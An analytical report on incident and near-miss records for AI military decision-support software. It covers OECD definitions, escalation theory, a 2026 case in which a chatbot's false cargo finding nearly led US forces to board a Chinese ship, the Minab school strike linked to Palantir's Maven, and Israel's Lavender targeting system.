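# Incident records and near-miss reporting for AI-enabled military decision support

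## What counts as an incident, a near miss and an escalation

Military decision support systems are computer programs that gather, interpret or rank information for a person who then decides what armed forces will do. The first ones, in the 1970s, ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Developers now mostly train them on data instead (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Companies also advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting briefings and intelligence reports.

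When AI decision-support software makes an error, a commander can mistake it for fact and act on it against another state. Incident records and near-miss reports are written accounts of such errors, kept by armed forces, regulators or outside researchers. Safety-critical industries have long kept such accounts. Very few are public for military AI, and the terms civilian bodies have developed for AI failures do not fit war well.

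### What the software does

Wood and colleagues place decision support within the observe-orient-decide-act loop, Colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software sorts raw intelligence, builds a picture of the situation, and then generates and ranks options, but it leaves any action to people.

The simplest use is summarizing intelligence. An analyst enters two hundred intercepted radio messages from a border district, and the software returns a paragraph on which units have moved. In target nomination, image-recognition software marks the vehicles in drone footage that resemble rocket launchers, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. For course-of-action advice, a staff officer enters the positions, fuel and terrain for a relief column, and the software returns several routes ranked by expected losses. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues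 (2024) reviewed largely American systems and found that officials and companies had proposed tasks of all three kinds.

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone activates it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) take this definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Probasco and colleagues likewise cover only cases where a human uses the system to make a decision, and exclude software that guides a missile in its final approach or controls a swarm of drones.

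In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making or carrying it out is less clear. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of chatbot-style products that identify enemy units, generate courses of action and send commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. An officer who approves each target nomination within seconds is deciding in name only. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the term "decision support" because it is widely used, but they do not assume that the software always supports the human's role.

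### Incident, near miss and hazard

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published definitions meant for all sectors. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out after a survey of more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, in their wording, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm under one of four headings:

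- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses count as hazards. An incident is "serious" if somebody dies.

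This scheme fits military use poorly. Suppose a targeting tool correctly identifies an enemy artillery battery and the strike kills its crew. The use of an AI system has led to deaths, so the event meets the OECD test for a serious incident, even though the software worked and the commander got the result he wanted. Now suppose armed aircraft head towards a neutral ship because of false intelligence, and someone catches the mistake in time. Under the scheme, that event is only a hazard, in the same class as a flaw in training data that has never affected anyone.

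Using the scheme's legal heading to count only unlawful harm would not fix the scheme. An honest mistake can kill civilians without breaching the laws of war, and recording such deaths is much of the purpose of a safety record. The four headings also don't mention damage to relations between states.

Much military action is meant to harm an enemy, so harm alone does not show that something went wrong. Incidents and near misses both require an error, meaning a false output, a failed function or a use the system was not fit for. An *incident* is an event in which such an error contributed to actual harm. A *near miss* is an event in which the error could have caused harm but did not, whether or not anyone intervened. A *hazard* is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet led to an event. For example, a unit that fights in forest might have an image classifier trained only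 on pictures of desert.

Some cases are hard to classify. A tool may mark a lorry as a missile carrier on false grounds, and the lorry may turn out to hold enemy soldiers. The error is still worth recording even though the strike succeeded. A boarding party may search the wrong ship and hurt nobody, but prompt the other side to put its fleet on alert. For the study of escalation, it seems sensible to treat a widening of the conflict as harm in its own right, which makes the second case an incident.

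### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, defines escalation risk as the probability and consequence of an enemy responding to one's actions with more intense force, or extending the confrontation to new capabilities, targets or domains. The strategic literature distinguishes several ways this can happen. The fullest treatment relevant here is *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force.

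In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or, as Thomas Schelling described in *Arms and Influence* (1966), to signal that worse may follow. Inadvertent escalation also starts from a deliberate act, but the actor doesn't realise that the act crosses a line that matters to the other side. In the classic account, from the 1980s, Barry Posen argued that NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines in a conventional war could make Moscow fear a nuclear first strike and push it towards using its own nuclear weapons early. The RAND researchers' main historical example is Korea in 1950, where UN forces drove north without expecting China to enter the war.

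Accidental escalation follows from events that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents Cold War accidents with US nuclear forces that could have led to escalation but did not.

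A decision support error is hard to assign to one type of escalation, because a commander who acts on a false report acts deliberately and may know that the act is provocative. The RAND researchers concede that their types can mix, and say that escalating on a false report "resembles accidental escalation in some ways". They list the Gulf of Tonkin among their accidental cases. In August 1964, two US destroyers defended themselves for hours against attacks that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and Congress then authorised the use of force to defend South Vietnam.

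A workable test for classifying an escalation is to ask what the commander would have done with correct information. If the commander would not have acted, the error caused the escalation, and it is accidental. If the information was correct but the commander misjudged how the other side would take the act, the escalation is inadvertent. The test does not clearly classify cases in which course-of-action software underrates an adversary's reaction, because the software's error is itself a misjudgement of the other side. A record of such a case should describe both the software's error and the commander's misjudgement.

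The distinction between accidents and inadvertent escalation matters because the remedies differ. The RAND researchers recommend reliable equipment, training and well-drawn rules of engagement to guard against accidents, and learning the adversary's thresholds and stating one's own to guard against inadvertent escalation. They also say that accidents mostly originate at the front line, which no longer holds if the error begins with an analyst's query at a distant headquarters.

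CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair caution against treating every near miss as a war narrowly avoided. But the argument applies less to decision support than it first appears to, because a false report can lead a policymaker to authorise an operation on untrue grounds.

### From error to conflict

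An error has to pass through several steps before it can start or widen a fight.

1. **Wrong input or output.** The data are stale, partial or planted by an enemy, or the software's answer does not follow from them. Unfamiliar conditions make this likelier. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model for spotting flooded buildings, trained on images of Houston, that may do badly on images of Russia or Germany.
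2. **Formal report.** Someone puts the output into a standard format and distributes it. Caveats, and any sign that a machine produced the text, can drop out here.
3. **Command decision.** A commander accepts the report and orders an operation.
4. **Movement of forces.** Ships, aircraft or troops take up position. The other side may notice.
5. **Contact.** Forces board, intercept or fire.
6. **The other side's response.** This may be nothing, a protest, or force.

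Many errors skip steps. An air-defence crew can go from a wrong label on a screen to a missile launch with no written report in between. Other errors stop partway. In the spring of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a chatbot's false finding about a cargo reached the fourth step. The *escalation probability* of a given kind of near miss is the chance that it would lead to conflict if it recurred. This probability depends on the steps that remained when the error stopped.

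A *barrier* is a human or technical check that can stop an error from reaching the next step. Examples include an analyst opening the source document before writing the report, a commander asking for a second source, and a rule that a boarding party must hail a ship and inspect its papers before using force. At the last step, the barrier may be a decision by the adversary's officers to wait for an explanation.

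Several barriers in a row give much better protection than one if they fail independently. Suppose three people review a report and each misses one error in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, one error in a thousand gets past all of them. If the second and third reviewers simply trust the first, one error in ten gets through, and the extra reviews increase confidence in the report without catching any more errors.

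Automation bias is a strong reason to expect the worse figure. It is the tendency to trust machine output too much, by accepting it without the checks people would apply to a colleague's work or by discounting evidence against it. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to AI decision support. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds a concern specific to language models, which can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, making users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. An analyst, a reviewer and a commander can all accept a fluent but invented justification for the same reason, in which case their checks are not independent.

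### What a record has to contain

A record needs at least the five items in the table below to be useful for counting and comparing events. The OECD's reporting template is a useful benchmark. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*).

| Item | Why it matters | Nearest field in the OECD template |
|---|---|---|
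| The event | Fixes what happened, when, and how far along the chain it got | Title and description (mandatory); date and country (optional) |
| System and version | An update can remove one error and introduce another | Name and version (optional) |
| The human's role | Shows who read, altered or approved the output | Relation of the system to the incident (mandatory); autonomy level (optional) |
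| The barrier that held | Shows how close the event came to harm, and which check worked | None; "actions taken" (optional) comes closest |
| Exposure | Turns a count of events into a rate | Breadth of deployment (optional), in bands from "pilot project" to "widespread" |

A submitter could therefore complete every mandatory field and still leave out the software's name, how much it was used and the check that caught the error. Press accounts have similar gaps. In the ship case, it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

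The field for the human's role is also flawed, because Perset and colleagues offer "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option. An analyst who trusted a chatbot too much and a saboteur would tick the same box, and a reader could tell them apart only from the free text. These faults can be fixed. The template is meant for every sector and already has an entry for national defence, and Perset and colleagues expect some users to make more fields mandatory.

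Discussions most often omit *exposure*, the amount of use against which events are counted. Ten false reports in a thousand would be alarming, but ten in ten million might be better than human analysts manage. The US defence department has said that more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. That total is too broad for estimating escalation risk, which requires the number of prompts that fed intelligence reports or target lists, presumably a far smaller figure.

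### Why such records are few

Secrecy is the obvious reason for an armed force not to publish its incident records. Wood and colleagues note that much about military systems is classified or only partly public, so outsiders must rely on educated guesses. A full incident record is more sensitive than a product description because an adversary would learn from it which system failed, under what conditions, and what data it used. An armed force may keep good records internally without publishing any.

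Fear of blame can discourage people inside a unit from reporting near misses. The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the error or let it through. A near miss also leaves no wreckage or casualties to force an inquiry, so whether anyone hears of it depends on how safe it is to speak up. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the anonymity of reporters and the enforcement of reporting as separate design choices. CSET recommends that military units appoint responsible AI officers to document system flaws and user mistakes, on the model of the services' existing mishap reports. This would make someone responsible for the task, though an officer inside the unit may face the same pressure to keep quiet.

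*Attribution* means deciding whether, and how much, the AI system contributed to an event. Even a willing investigator may find this hard, because several people may have edited the software's output and merged it with other intelligence by the time forces move. Nadibaidze and colleagues say that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise role of these systems in a particular use of force. Self-interest can also bias the answer. A unit may blame the software to protect its people, and the office that bought the software may blame the user.

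The *reporting probability*, the chance that a given record includes an event that happened, is probably low for these reasons, and it is certainly uneven. An operation halted with aircraft already in the air has dozens of witnesses, whereas an analyst who spots a false sentence and deletes it is the only witness and has little reason to write anything down. Anyone counting incidents from public records has to allow for this, because the records will contain mostly errors that got far along the chain and very few that the first barrier caught.

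## The Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the United States' war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated among US forces falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had got the claim from a chatbot, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship by the time officials found the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

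Almost everything the public knows about the event comes from that one CNN article. Other outlets retold it within days but added very little reporting, so the number of articles doesn't indicate how well supported the story is. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on a technology news site, reproduces several paragraphs of CNN's text, so readers can see where the retellings depart from the original.

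### Who told CNN what

Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Three people therefore described how far the operation got, though Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes both details to all four.

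The two most quoted phrases come from one person, who called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two people, which makes the alarm look more widely shared than it was. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* goes further and describes the potential conflict as a third world war. CNN itself says more mildly that a US operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict".

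Four sources are good support for a story about classified work, and the outline is probably correct. But readers cannot tell how close the four were to the operation, or whether any of them wanted to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Hindustan Times added that neither had issued an official statement.

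Chinese analysts responded in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that, without sharing algorithms or military models, the two countries could set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. China's defence ministry had criticised American military AI in March, before the story broke. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, the ministry's spokesman was responding to reports about the Pentagon's demands on technology companies when he warned against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions".

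### From the manifest to the aircraft

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo.

Accounts differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. Hindustan Times describes software that drew on the government's holdings, whereas The Indian Express reports that the analyst entered the material. If the software retrieved it, the analyst may never have seen the passages behind the answer, but an analyst who supplied the material could have checked the answer against it with little effort.

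CNN's sources call the error a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent statement that a language model generates without support in its data. The published facts fit other explanations too. The software may have misread a real entry, since some industrial equipment has both civil and nuclear uses. Or it may have matched the manifest with an intercept about another vessel. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

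The chatbot's share of the blame also depends on what the ship was actually carrying. If the manifest listed equipment with known nuclear uses, a human analyst working alone might have made the same mistake. In its summary of the story, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst.

The first barrier, the analyst's own check of the answer against the manifest, failed. Research on chatbot users suggests possible reasons. Defense One (2026), a military news site, describes Wharton research which found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. It also cites a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence.

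Some older intelligence officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian rendering of the CNN article. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. These explanations are general complaints, and the accounts do not give this analyst's age, experience or workload.

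A second barrier could have been a colleague's review of the report before it went out, but no such review appears in any account. If the analyst could distribute the report alone, the remedy would be to require a review, and if a reviewer read it and let it through, the remedy would be to change what reviewers look at.

Commanders were the third barrier. They treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive. If they had demanded a second, independent source, the operation would probably have stopped at this point. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly called in Global Times for checking information against multiple sources.

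That rule is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer than it sounds. In this case, one piece of software had connected public information with intercepts, and a reader could have mistaken its answer for a finding that each kind of evidence supported separately. A useful second source would have to support the claim about the cargo and not come from the same query.

### The check that worked

Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation. By then the error had led to the movement of forces, the fourth of the six steps from error to conflict. They halted the operation before any action on the water, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

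CNN reports that the recheck found AI had helped generate the report and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, but it does not say which officials discovered first. If they learned about the chatbot first and grew suspicious, a line at the top of the report disclosing the use of AI might have prompted the same doubts before any aircraft took off. If they first went back to the manifest and found that the claim did not match, a disclosure line would have helped less than a rule requiring someone to open the source document.

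The accounts also do not explain why anyone looked again. The event is more alarming if the second look came from one officer's hunch, which would be luck, than if it came from a routine review before every boarding, which the next false report should also face.

The system arguably worked. Staff can recall aircraft but cannot undo a boarding, so they may reasonably begin moving aircraft while still checking the intelligence. On that view, it was sensible to save the closest scrutiny for the last moment when the operation could still be called off. This argument would be stronger if the recheck was planned. CNN's phrase "only just before" suggests that it was not, but the phrase is a journalist's summary and doesn't specify how many minutes or hours.

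### What the standard format added

After getting the false answer, the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report. The accounts describe no new factual error from this step, but it probably did much to spread the existing one. Ynetnews describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says officials treated it as regular intelligence.

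Readers of a standard report cannot repeat the analyst's work, so they take the familiar layout as a sign that someone has followed the usual procedure. They had some reason to trust it when people wrote these reports by hand, because setting out the evidence line by line gave the analyst another chance to notice that it did not support the conclusion. Software can produce the same layout in seconds from a claim that nobody has checked.

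The report apparently carried no clear notice that AI had helped write it, since officials discovered this only during the recheck. It is also unclear whether the report stated a confidence level or cited the manifest, either of which would have given a sceptical reader a starting point for checking it.

An analyst who believed the chatbot's false claim could have typed it up by hand, and commanders would have trusted that report just as much. The format was a weak guarantee of accuracy before chatbots existed, and automated formatting weakens it further by removing the manual work that gave the analyst a second look at the claim.

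### Whether it "almost started a war"

Had the recheck not happened, a war between the United States and China would still have required at least the following:

1. A commander gives the final order to board.
2. The crew or a nearby Chinese warship resists, or the boarding goes wrong in some other way.
3. People die, or China decides to treat the seizure itself as an attack.
4. Beijing responds with force instead of a protest, in spite of any American explanation.
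5. Washington fights back instead of backing down.

Other boardings in 2026 give some idea of how likely these steps were. Reuters' *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that US forces had been intercepting commercial ships and oil tankers in the Indian Ocean for months. They tended to give long warnings before using force. In *Cận cảnh lính thuỷ đánh bộ Mỹ đổ bộ lên tàu Iran*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong relays the US military's account that a destroyer fired into the engine room of the Iranian ship Touska in April after six hours of ignored warnings, and that troops then roped down onto the deck. Associated Press' *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the crew of a tanker running the blockade of Iran dismissed nearly 60 verbal warnings before US forces fired.

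Hours of warnings would have given the Chinese crew time to call home and Beijing time to call Washington. But a team looking for nuclear components might have preferred surprise, so the crew could not throw anything overboard. No account describes how the boarding party meant to approach.

The closest comparison involves Russia, another nuclear power. On 7 January 2026, after a chase lasting weeks, US forces seized the Russian-flagged tanker Marinera south of Iceland. Harvey (2026), in *What we know about the US seizure of a Russian-flagged oil tanker*, reports that Moscow had sent a submarine to escort the ship and Russia's transport ministry condemned the seizure as unlawful. The White House press secretary dismissed the risk of a confrontation. Harvey describes diplomatic anger but no exchange of fire.

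The Marinera is an imperfect guide to what China would have done. The tanker was under US sanctions, and its crew had painted the Russian flag on its side during the pursuit, so Moscow arguably had less at stake than Beijing would have had in an established Chinese vessel. The Americans also knew which ship they were seizing and why. In the Chinese case, they would have searched the cargo and found nothing to justify the boarding. The matter might have ended with an apology, or Beijing might have concluded that the nuclear allegation was a pretext, at a time when US forces were already fighting in the region.

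On this evidence, the source's phrase overstates how close the two countries came. A boarding would most likely have led to a serious diplomatic dispute, as The Maritime Executive also judged. Even an angry protest would not have counted as escalation.

The event still qualifies as an escalation near miss. The error had set armed forces in motion against the ship of a state outside the war and could have widened the conflict. The only barrier known to have worked on the American side did so at the last moment. If a boarding had led to fighting, the escalation would have been accidental, because a commander who knew the true cargo would have had no reason to intercept the ship.

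### Earlier errors and the missing standard

One of CNN's sources said that the intelligence community had seen other hallucinations of this type since AI tools began to spread through the government. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* also attributes this claim to one source, while The Maritime Executive attributes it to "sources". The claim is plausible for tools in such wide use, but it includes no dates, numbers or consequences, so it adds no incidents that anyone can count. The earlier errors may have been trivial, or analysts may have caught them at their desks. Some may remain in reports that nobody has rechecked.

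Several US officials backed the complaint about standards, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. They told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and have no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop during targeting would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

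Although there was no common standard, Special Operations Command may have had its own rule on checking AI output. If it did, and the analyst broke it, a new government-wide standard might have changed little.

Officials also worry that stricter checks would slow them down. They want AI because it shortens the time from raw intelligence to decision, and they fear falling behind China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to its use, and his strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. One of CNN's sources responded to the argument for speed by saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

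A verification rule need not slow most of this work, because few chatbot answers lead to an armed boarding. The rule could require officials to trace a claim to its source document only when a report would send forces against another state's ship, aircraft or territory. In this case, officials evidently managed such a check in the time left before the operation.

### The record a proper report would have contained

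The table below is an incident record filled in from the published accounts. It expands the five basic items and adds follow-up. A blank means the answer is not in those accounts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Event** | |
| Exact date | |
| Place | At sea, Middle East |
| False output | A Chinese ship's cargo identified as components of a nuclear weapons programme |
| True cargo | |
| Furthest step reached | Movement of forces: aircraft in the air, armed personnel preparing to board |
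| Harm | None reported |
| **System** | |
| Name and supplier | |
| Version | |
| Data behind the answer | Intelligence on the ship's manifest, open-source information, signals intelligence |
| **Human role** | |
| User | Analyst, Special Operations Command |
| Analyst's checks before release | |
| Reviewer before release | |
| Officer who ordered the preparations | |
| **Barrier** | |
| Barrier that held | Closer review of the report shortly before the planned operation |
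| Who ordered the review, and why | |
| Time from release of the report to discovery | |
| Time left before boarding | |
| **Exposure** | |
| Reports written with the same tool in the same period | |
| **Follow-up** | |
| Correction sent to everyone who received the report | |
| Inquiry, findings and changes made | |

Of the missing details, the system's name has drawn the most speculation. The New Republic points to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which Hegseth promoted partly for its ability to format documents, but notes that nobody has confirmed the link. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several companies with agreements to supply the department. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, whether the chatbot was a government or a commercial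 product may be a poor guide to how prone it was to this error. The exact version would still matter to anyone trying to reproduce the error.

Special Operations Command could probably fill in many of the blanks from its own files. If the chatbot ran on a government network, logs may contain the analyst's question, the answer and the documents it drew on. The entry on corrections deserves more attention because the false report circulated across the US military, and a chatbot could use any uncorrected copy in a database as evidence the next time an analyst asks about the same ship.

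## The Minab school strike and Israel's Lavender system

The Chinese ship incident ended without harm. Reporters have linked decision support software to large-scale civilian deaths in two other cases: an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, and Israel's use of a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza from October 2023. Both cases are better documented than the ship incident, but outsiders still cannot say how much the software contributed to the deaths.

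### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the school became a target, drawing on what unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg.

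Iran's government puts the death toll at 168, according to its deputy foreign minister in Tehran Times' *Iran to pursue legal case over US strike on Minab school*. In *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays Iranian television's report that 123 of them were children aged 7 to 12. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

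Some early reports gave higher totals. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) listed 168 students and 14 teachers, possibly because it mistook the Iranian total for a count of students alone. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted in March that the US government had not confirmed any toll and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the official one. The totals still vary, but later reports agree closely on the number of children.

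Accounts of the attack also differ. The officials describe two missiles, but Tehran Times reports three hits at intervals. A photo caption in the Fox News article gives the time between two strikes as about 40 minutes. If that is correct, American forces had a chance to find out what the first missile had hit.

### The official findings

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that US forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires to convict.

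The Pentagon has published nothing comparable. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. ARY News reported in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but it was relaying a leaked preliminary finding. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

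Officials told Bloomberg that the final report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In November, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report, as ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect, because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete.

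Iran has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries. The American case is unlikely to lead to disclosure of the targeting files, because US law bars damages claims over the military's combat activities in wartime.

### How the school stayed on the target list

American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years before the strike. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Centcom later drew up the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings relayed by ARY News.

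The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into the Maven Smart System before the war. Maven is Palantir's software for planning and coordinating military operations, and it combines more than 150 data inputs. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

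The officials said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

No civilian-harm specialists reviewed the Minab site either. These specialists map the civilians around a proposed target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. They had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, although no rule required it. Hegseth had cut their teams by roughly 90 per cent across the Pentagon, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

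### Rival explanations

The stale record is the best-supported cause because several accounts of the internal investigation agree on it. It explains how the school got onto a list of candidate targets but not why nobody removed it.

Human error could explain that. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had displayed warnings that the target information was out of date, and that users ignored them. This seems to conflict with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to flag stale intelligence. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the original database but did not carry over into Maven.

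The public evidence that the AI itself produced a false output is weak. The officials who say Maven "recommended" the site could mean that a model ranked it highly, or only that the software filtered a list by criteria officers had chosen. Journalists have reported that Maven also incorporates Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but they have not shown that it played any part in choosing this target.

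The speed of the campaign may also have been a cause. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff working to that deadline might have skipped checks whatever software they used. But Maven helped them list that many targets in the time available, so the effects of speed and software are hard to separate.

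The UN mission, by contrast, found that the United States had relied on information suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it. The Washington Post reported in March that intelligence had labelled the school a factory or an arms depot. Information about a commander's whereabouts would normally come from a recent report, and a building's label from an old database entry. Planners may have combined a recent tip about the commander with an outdated map of the compound.

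The Pentagon's files could distinguish between these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale database | The target file cites only the old classification and old imagery | The file includes recent imagery or the analyst's 2019 remarks |
| Human error | A reviewer saw a warning and dismissed it | The warnings never reached the reviewers |
| False AI output | The same version of Maven, run again on the same data, produces a label or ranking the data do not justify | Maven passed on the old classification unchanged |
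| Speed | Staff shortened or skipped the usual checks to meet the deadline | Staff completed the usual checks well before the rush |
| Tip about a commander | The file contains a dated report placing him there shortly before the strike | The file contains no such report |

### The attribution problem

Several of these explanations may be true together, so it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the software. One approach is to ask whether the strike would still have happened if a single factor had been different. It almost certainly would not have happened with an up-to-date record, but it is much harder to say what would have happened without Maven.

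Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In July, CIA Director George Tenet told Congress that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, had used a faulty method to locate it, and had checked the location against databases that still listed the embassy's old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target, but his concerns did not stop the strike.

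The Belgrade case suggests that the Minab strike could plausibly have happened without AI, but Maven may still have contributed. If staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence, and Palantir is right that Maven was not meant to do this, they used it for a purpose it was unfit for, and the strike qualifies as a decision support incident even if Maven reproduced its data perfectly. If staff used Maven only to display a list they had already checked, the strike should be classed with older intelligence failures.

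Based on the public evidence, over-reliance on Maven seems more likely than not. But that evidence comes from unnamed officials, who may want to protect the commanders, and Palantir has an equally clear interest in blaming the data.

The company's actions since the strike may offer better evidence. It has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Dividing the number of stale records found by the number of targets checked would give a first estimate of how common the problem is, but neither number is public.

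### The Lavender investigation

The question at Minab was whether software should have caught a bad record, whereas Israel's Lavender software itself marked people as potential targets. The main public source on Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war described the system to him.

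Developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then searched surveillance data on Gaza's residents for similar features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. People who scored above a threshold set by the army became potential targets, as many as 37,000 of them early in the war.

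One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army often bombed junior militants at home, and two officers said that in the first weeks of the war it permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

Lavender's reported error rate of about 10 per cent came from an internal check roughly two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They judged that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then authorised its wide use. The people it wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

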